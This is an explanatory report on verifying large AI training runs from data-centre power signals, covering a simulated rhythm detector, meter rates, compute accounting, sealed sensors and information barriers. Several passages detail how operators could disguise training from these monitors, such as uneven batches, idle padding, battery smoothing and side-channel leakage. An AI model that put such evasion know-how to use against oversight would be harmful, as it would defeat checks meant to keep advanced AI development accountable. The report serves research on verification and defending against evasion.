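The bound on hidden computation uses only the total energy, but power also follows a pattern over time. In a large training job, thousands of GPUs work, wait and start again together, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls. This pattern has been measured in real data centres, but the detector designed to find it has so far worked only on simulated power data.

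### Why thousands of GPUs rise and fall together

In data-parallel training, the GPUs must all average their gradients before any of them can start the next step, so they all wait for the slowest one. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while it computes and close to its idle power while it exchanges gradients. The cycle can take anywhere from a second or less to a few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

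A training job can stand out on a building's meter because its GPUs' power rises and falls in step, so the swings add up. Inference makes each GPU's power fluctuate too, but those swings are more independent and largely cancel out. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 GPUs swings by 400 watts. The total swings by 4 megawatts if they swing in step, but typically by only about 40 kilowatts if they swing independently, because the typical total then grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. For 100,000 H100s in step, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates a swing of 66.7 megawatts.

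Power stations can't follow such fast changes. According to NVIDIA, they can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Regular swings can also cause resonance, in which small pushes at the right interval build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges of concern: below 1 Hz for long transmission lines, about 1 to 2.5 Hz for neighbouring generators, and above 7 Hz for turbine shafts. In their recording of a large training job on H100s, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the first two ranges. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power part of the cycle, which could affect turbine shafts.

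### Measurements from servers to data centres

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows that when eight servers trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights, their power draw dropped simultaneously at regular intervals.

The level of power is much less informative. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s once a minute. Its median power was 7.92 kilowatts while it trained a model based on Llama 2, and 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that involved no training. Readings taken once a minute are far too infrequent to show the rhythm that might have distinguished the two workloads.

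Patel and colleagues measured power in cloud data centres, from single GPUs up to rows of racks. They found that training left only about 3 per cent of the power capacity free for extra servers, while inference left about 21 per cent, as reported in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026). Training servers reach their peaks together, whereas inference servers tend to peak at different times. Vercellino and colleagues also measured AI jobs on H100s ten times a second, but used a model to scale the results up to a whole facility. They note that large cloud companies rarely disclose how much power their facilities use.

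*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) comes closest to a measurement of a whole facility. It reports large power swings at the scale of a data centre when one job uses most of the GPUs. But it is about managing power, and no published study seems to have tested a training detector on a real building's meter.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham built such a detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and tested it on simulated five-minute recordings. They simulated training with a model adapted from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, a job runs 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and its power drops by about 30 per cent while the GPUs exchange gradients. Ko and Zhu based these figures on published measurements but had no facility data to check them against.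 Kimpson and colleagues simulated inference with their own model, which they have not compared with real recordings.

The rhythm of a real job drifts. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow every step for anything from tens of seconds to hours. In a spectrum of the whole recording, a drifting rhythm spreads over many frequencies and its peak shrinks. The detector therefore follows the rhythm from moment to moment:

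1. It cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. It calculates a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 of them between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It divides each spectrum by its median and takes the logarithm, so that a general rise in power does not look like a rhythm.
4. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the strongest path that changes frequency only slowly.

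The score of the best path is

V = (1/36) · max [Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

where k_j is the position from 1 to 23 that the path takes in frame j, and L is the logarithm from the third step. The second sum is a penalty of one point for every position the path moves.

Suppose the training rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median and so adds about 3 points per frame, while other frequencies add nothing. If the rhythm moves two positions and stays there, a path that follows it loses 2 points once and gains 3 in every later frame. If the rhythm moves two positions for only one frame, a path that follows it there and back loses 4 points and gains 3, so the best path does not follow it.

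The detector flags training when V exceeds a threshold, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of simulated inference recordings. It detected every undisguised run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 per cent when it drifted by 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at a fixed frequency, detected 98 per cent of runs without drift but only 23 per cent with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

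A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day on each meter. The true rate is also uncertain, because the threshold came from only 200 simulated inference recordings, two of which it wrongly flagged as training.

### The slowest meter that works

In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Many meters average for longer and, like the meters built into GPUs, show a flat reading when each average spans a whole number of training steps. The share of a swing that survives averaging is

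|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

where f is the frequency of the swing and τ is the length of the average in seconds.

| Steps per second | 0.1-second average | 0.5-second average | 1-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 30% | 21% |

The detector still found 94 per cent of runs with readings averaged over half a second, but only 32 per cent with readings averaged over one second. It found 33 per cent with one reading a second and no averaging.

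Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears as a false rhythm at 0.7 Hz, which the detector can track just as well. A meter with an anti-aliasing filter would remove the 1.3 Hz rhythm, so it would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

A verifier would probably have to install its own meters, because the rack meters in the 100-megawatt cluster average over one second and the system logs their readings only every few seconds.

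Slower readings may still help if a job runs at several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the one-second readings that grid operators already collect from substations. They calculate how much of the fluctuation at N substations follows a single common pattern. If every pair of substations has the same correlation ρ, this share is

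(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For three substations, it is 33 per cent if their loads are unrelated and 87 per cent if ρ is 0.8. The method distinguished synchronised from normal periods on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. However, it looks for episodes lasting 10 to 30 seconds, so it would not detect a one-second training rhythm. Shared causes such as cooling cycles can also raise the correlation.

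### Runs that the operator tries to disguise

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising a run, at 46 settings in all. The detector still found at least 95 per cent of runs at 43 of these settings. Adding idle time hid at most 24 per cent of five-minute windows, at a setting that made training take about 2.6 times as long.

Making the training steps extremely uneven was the only disguise that worked well. The most effective version hid 73 per cent of windows without slowing the GPUs, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. Averaging gradients over more examples brings diminishing returns, so the largest steps waste much of their computation. In tests with a model of 30 million weights, two versions of this disguise needed 93 and 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result as ordinary training. Adjusting the training settings to suit the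 disguise reduced the 93 per cent to 81 per cent. The extra computation needed depends on how large a batch the model can use efficiently, so it could be quite different for a leading model.

A verifier can also combine evidence from many windows. Kimpson and colleagues compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows to find p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They then multiplied together the values of

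e = 1 / (2√p)

and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window in the top 1 per cent multiplies the evidence by 5, while one that scores below all the others halves it. A window that beats all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two of these in a row would trigger the alarm within ten minutes. On average, honest inference multiplies the evidence by 1, which keeps false alarms rare however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, there were three.

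This test caught 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs within a day. Watching for longer would not have helped much, because for 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not grow on average. The test took no more than six hours to catch every run that used the other version of the disguise.

In another test, the detector flagged every run, even when the main job used as little as 20 per cent of the AI power. But the rest of the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms, so the test gives little evidence about a small training run in a facility that mostly serves users.

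### Other loads with the same rhythm

The detector finds a rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a GPU's power controller switching back and forth. More elaborate classifiers, which used features such as the shape of each cycle, misclassified at least 97 per cent of these recordings as training.

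Some of these errors were inevitable. One load did all the computation of training but discarded each weight update. The researchers simulated it with the same model as real training, so no analysis of the power could have told the two apart.

The power controller may matter less in a large facility. In tests, the controller of a single A100 produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, but controllers on different GPUs should not act in step, so their combined effect should grow much more slowly than that of training as GPUs are added. A verifier could also list each facility's known rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who learned the list could try to run training at one of those frequencies.

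### Batteries and smoothing

Operators have good reasons to flatten the power swings, whether or not they want to hide what they are running. Choukse and colleagues compare three methods: running extra work whenever a GPU's power drops, setting a minimum power for each GPU, and storing energy in the racks.

The 100-megawatt cluster used the first method. Its software ran pointless calculations during the dips, which slowed training by less than 3 per cent. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that this completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster. A faint rhythm might still have remained, since the detector in simulations by Kimpson and colleagues found every run even when the operator filled in the dips.

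NVIDIA's GB200 has the second method built into its hardware. The minimum power can be set no higher than 90 per cent of the GPU's maximum, and short peaks can exceed that maximum by 10 per cent, so some fluctuation can remain. When Choukse and colleagues simulated the 90 per cent setting on their recorded job, energy use rose by 10.5 per cent.

Storage wastes less energy and could flatten the load almost entirely. Suppose the 100,000 H100s above take one second per step and spend 0.2 seconds of it at low power. A battery would have to absorb about 53 megawatts during each dip, but this adds up to only about 3 kilowatt-hours, much less than an electric car's battery holds. The difficulty is handling that much power and withstanding the wear from charging and discharging 86,400 times a day. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage that flattens the load completely.

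If the battery serves a whole building or row of racks, the verifier can put a meter between it and the GPUs. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But Choukse and colleagues recommend storage inside the racks, which would force the verifier to measure much closer to the chips. Moving the meter doesn't help against the other two methods, because they change the power draw of the GPUs themselves.

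### Training without one shared rhythm

The detector searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, so it could miss a job whose steps take longer than about 3.3 seconds, even if the operator is not trying to hide it. Some of the job's peaks may still fall within that range, at multiples of its basic frequency. The verifier could also search lower frequencies by using longer frames.

GPUs can also train asynchronously, exchanging updates at different times, although Choukse and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate or slow its learning. They still encourage developers to explore such methods, because these would reduce strain on the grid. Kimpson and colleagues tested the classifiers on one "asynchronous" run, which was recognised in 47 to 100 per cent of recordings. But they simulated it as an ordinary rhythm that drifts and slips, so the result does not apply to training with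 no common rhythm.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, already uses less synchronous setups. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tests systems in which some GPUs generate answers while others update the weights, with and without keeping the two groups in step. Generating answers is inference, so part of such a job's power draw would look like that of serving users.

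## What would oversight of AI systems with these signals require?

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) began the discussion of how an outside party could verify rules on large training runs. Shavit and others proposed that a verifier re-run random segments of a declared run and check that they roughly reproduce the claimed results. This can confirm that the operator did the declared work, but it does not rule out undeclared work.

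Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide verification into four tasks:

1. confirming that the declared work happened as described
2. checking that it followed the rules, for example that a model passed a required safety test
3. looking for undeclared work in known data centres
4. looking for hidden data centres

An operator who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst. For example, excellent power sensors are of little use if the operator can train a model in a building the verifier doesn't know about.

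Power and current sensors are mainly useful for detecting undeclared work in known data centres. Baker and colleagues would combine them with trusted chips that re-run samples of the declared work and test the declared models, and with inspections that track AI chips from manufacture to destruction. They treat a classifier that only separates training from inference as a supplement, because it can't enforce a rule that allows some kinds of training and forbids others. Enforcing such a rule requires a finer check, such as comparing the measured current with recordings of declared jobs.

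Sensors are one of six largely independent layers in this proposal:

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A direct record of the code and data a chip used | Hardware flaws are hard to fix after manufacture |
| Network taps | The data that chips exchange | Encryption; complete coverage needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and other analogue sensors | A check that doesn't rely on the chip's own security | Imprecise, so small jobs can go unnoticed |
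| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any violation, including hidden data centres | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions that reveal what nobody meant to disclose | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence agencies | Evidence gathered without the operator's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Whistleblowers and interviews can also protect the sensors, because an operator needs staff to tamper with them. Large AI projects involve many people who could talk. The published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google DeepMind's Gemini list 1,254. These numbers may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

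Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification methods for three example policy goals. They concluded in November 2024 that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them.

### Accounting for the chips' time

A verifier can look for undeclared work by comparing how long the chips were busy with how long the declared work should have taken:

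chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Here the sensor only has to show when the chips are active, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an electricity meter on each server might be enough. Choosing a figure for utilisation is harder, because it can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

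Suppose 1,000 A100s are busy for 30 days, a total of 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares a job that would take all that time at 40 per cent utilisation. If the operator secretly achieves 50 per cent, the job takes only 576,000 chip-hours, which leaves 144,000 for hidden work. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent to prevent this, an honest operator that achieves only 40 per cent will have 144,000 chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

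The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used. On the A100, however, this method could miss hidden work that exceeds the GPU's entire capacity in the declared number format.

A third method counts only the hours in which the current matches a declared job, as in Kimpson's signature check. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might find a way to finish the declared job faster without changing its signature, and run hidden work in the time saved. Kimpson tested other disguises but not this one.

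### Telemetry or the verifier's own sensor?

A verifier can either read the telemetry that the operator's chips already produce or install its own sensors:

| | Telemetry from the operator's chips | Sensor owned by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and PCIe traffic | Usually one, such as current |
| Speed | At most tens of readings a second | Up to millions of samples a second |
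| How an operator could cheat | Invent readings or replay old ones | Disguise the work, or bypass the sensor |
| Protection needed | Tamper-resistant measurement and reporting inside the chip | Seals, cameras and inspections |
| Installation | Little new equipment, if the chips are secure enough | Physical access to each monitored server or rack |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The sensor's designer and manufacturer |

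To make telemetry trustworthy, the chip could sign each reading with a secret key that the operator cannot extract. Each signed message would also need to include something new, such as a random number from the verifier, so that the operator could not replay old readings. The chip would also need secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run. Gargiulo and Kulp call for research on reporting channels of this kind and point to earlier work on governance hardware, including O'Gara and colleagues (2025) and work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG (2025).

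Different versions of FlexHEG have used the two main ways to put verification hardware around existing chips. Earlier versions emphasised sealed servers that block prohibited work, while recent ones use devices that intercept the traffic between chips. A server that can block work enforces the rules as well as checking compliance. This creates a new danger, because whoever controls the permissions could shut down a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

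Signed telemetry is only as secure as the key that signs it, and the TEE.fail attack extracted similar keys from Intel's and AMD's protection systems. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had obtained. Leading AI chips lack these modules, which are circuits dedicated to protecting secrets. If the chips proved insecure, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

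A separate sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and its designers can put security before speed. It can also monitor chips that are already in use. However, it requires physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### Sealing and calibrating the sensor

Kimpson assumed that the operator could not touch the probe, but in a real data centre the operator's staff maintain the machines it is attached to. The verifier would therefore need enclosures that show signs of tampering, cameras, and random inspections to check that the seals are intact. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, because a sensor on one cable doesn't measure current that arrives through another. They could compare the readings with the heat the cooling system removes.

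The operator also has reason to be suspicious, because a device attached to its chips could be built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The operator could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and keep the rest disconnected from the internet. If 5 per cent of the devices contained a hidden transmitter, dismantling 60 would give the operator about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would read the logs on site while the operator watched, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do.

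Seals don't protect the reference recordings, which the verifier has to make while the operator's software runs on the chip. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 28 minutes of declared work. When he added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor completely missed one training run that shared the GPU with inference. The monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, so the verifier also has to test it with disguised training.

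### Beyond the kind of job

Some rules might depend on which model is running or what people use it for. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, investigated whether power draw can reveal this on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The sensors were small circuits on the same chip that detect changes in supply voltage, much closer to the computation than a coil on a cable. The networks were small classifiers with one-bit weights and intermediate results.

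To identify a model, Meyers and co-workers gave it 128 specially designed images, called challenges, and measured how much power it drew for each. They designed the challenges using an estimate of power based on the model's weights:

P(x) = Σ (‖W_l x_(l−1)‖₁ + ‖φ(W_l x_(l−1))‖₁)

Here x is the image, W_l contains the weights of layer l, x_(l−1) is that layer's input and φ is its activation function. The bars mean the sum of absolute values, so the formula adds up the size of each layer's results before and after activation. An optimisation program adjusted the images so that processing some should use a lot of power and processing the rest very little. It also made them unlike the training images, because models trained on the same data tend to behave alike on familiar inputs but may differ unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary images of digits did not work as challenges.

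On the correct model, 91 to 100 per cent of the challenges produced the expected high or low power. On other models of the same design, 38 to 70 per cent did, so a threshold of 90 per cent identified every model correctly. The test covered ten models, two boards and temperatures from 0 to 45 °C.

This method would be harder for a verifier to use than for the owner of a stolen model, because designing the challenges requires the model's weights. The operator could design them, but the verifier would then have to check that they identify the declared model. The experiments also compared only different models, not a model and a lightly retrained copy of itself, which a verifier might need to tell apart.

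Meyers also used the voltage sensors to detect inputs unlike those the network had learned from. The detector learned the normal range of power and flagged anything outside it. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of normal inputs, it missed the following shares of unusual ones:

| Normal inputs | Unusual inputs | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | Photographs of objects and animals | 13% |
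| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | 31% |
| Handwritten digits | Distorted digits | 67% |
| Photographs of objects and animals | Traffic signs | 78% |

In the first test, the detector missed two-thirds of the distorted digits, which were the closest to the normal inputs. Oversight of a chatbot could face the same problem, because a dangerous question may look much like a harmless one. An unusual question may also be innocent.

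A similar detector looked for hardware faults. It monitored a traffic-sign classifier processing 30 images a second, and took 0.37 seconds to detect that 5 per cent of the stored weights had flipped. It could not detect flips in 1 per cent of the weights within an acceptable time, though those flips reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

None of these experiments involved a large language model or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), and Meyers leaves transformers and larger models to future work. The experiments give no evidence that a sensor could reveal what an agent is trying to do.

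### Secrecy and the lesson of warhead inspections

The voltage sensors that detect unusual inputs can also expose private ones. In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, Meyers reports reconstructing images and sounds from single power traces, with up to 96 per cent recognition accuracy.

Slower sampling would not solve this problem on a single GPU. The H200 classifier still worked well at 38,000 samples a second, but researchers have recovered neural network architectures from radio emissions with only 10,000. A meter for a whole data centre can detect training with a few samples a second, which should reveal much less about individual layers. It could still show when a company starts a large training run and how long each step takes.

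An operator might also hide prohibited work by training a model to leak less information through its power draw. Meyers and co-workers did this with a digit classifier. The share of digits reconstructed from power measurements that the original classifier could recognise fell from 39 to 22 per cent, and the protected classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In other experiments, training a network to leak more improved the recovery of its outputs from its power draw by up to 33 per cent, so a disloyal employee could perhaps use a power trace to smuggle information out.

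An information barrier, a device that takes in a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed answer, would let the verifier use a detailed signal without seeing it. Kimpson's equipment recorded about 200,000 two-byte samples a second, or 35 gigabytes a day. A sealed computer beside the GPU could analyse these samples, delete them and release one bit for each five-second window, or about two kilobytes a day. Reporting only alarms would release even less.

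Re-running declared work needs a larger version of the same idea. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of trusted chips that both sides secure. The verifier would supply and protect the chips, while the operator would control the room around them, block radio emissions and check everything that leaves. Models and data could go in, but only short results such as "pass" or "fail" could come out. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

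Warhead inspectors have a similar problem, because radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. Yan and Glaser (2015) review two types of inspection system in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*. An attribute system checks for agreed properties, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object with a recording of a genuine warhead. Either can use an information barrier that shows inspectors only the result.

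A classifier that looks for general signs of training resembles an attribute system. It doesn't need a recording of each declared job, but it may be wrong about a new type of model. Kimpson noted that the signature check resembles a template system.

Inspectors can measure a warhead once under controlled conditions because it is a fixed object, but a GPU can switch jobs in a fraction of a second, so the verifier has to monitor it continuously. A software update can also make the reference measurement out of date. A match with the reference is evidence that a warhead is genuine, but it proves less about a GPU, because the verifier also needs to know that nothing else was running, including work too small to change the signal noticeably.

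### Cost, access and evasion

The proposals themselves raise the main practical objections. Precise monitoring could require a sensor for every AI chip in a data centre. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so this would take millions of sensors. They reply that the sensors could be simple, and that one per rack might be enough if the verifier accepts larger errors.

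Those errors could be serious at a large facility. If rack sensors miss hidden work that uses 3 per cent of computing capacity, an operator with 100,000 GPUs could use the equivalent of 3,000 for it. Baker and colleagues define large-scale work as using thousands of chips for several months, so the sensors could miss the kind of work they are supposed to detect. Rack sensors therefore seem better suited to ruling out very large violations than to enforcing a low limit.

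Operators may also refuse to let foreign inspectors and equipment near their most valuable machines. Arms control offers some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, but this would not force a state to join, and sensors would not cover data centres outside the agreement.

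A determined operator would also try harder to avoid detection than the researchers have so far. The best counterargument is that the operator would have to fool several layers of oversight at once. A disguise that fools measurements of electric current may still fail when the verifier re-runs the declared work, and the engineers who developed it could report it. This argument is much weaker if the other layers haven't been put into practice.

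As chips and training methods improve, an operator can also hide the training of a more capable model within the same margin of error. Baker and colleagues expect sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while society prepares defences against capabilities that will eventually spread.

In November 2026, Kimpson still described verifying AI work from its power draw as a proposal, and wrote that agreements on AI computing "will need" verification methods. Gargiulo and Kulp had noted in September that deploying a probe would itself require regulation. Both studies used an H200 that Amodo Design hosts for security research, so neither tested whether a commercial operator would accept such a probe in a working data centre.
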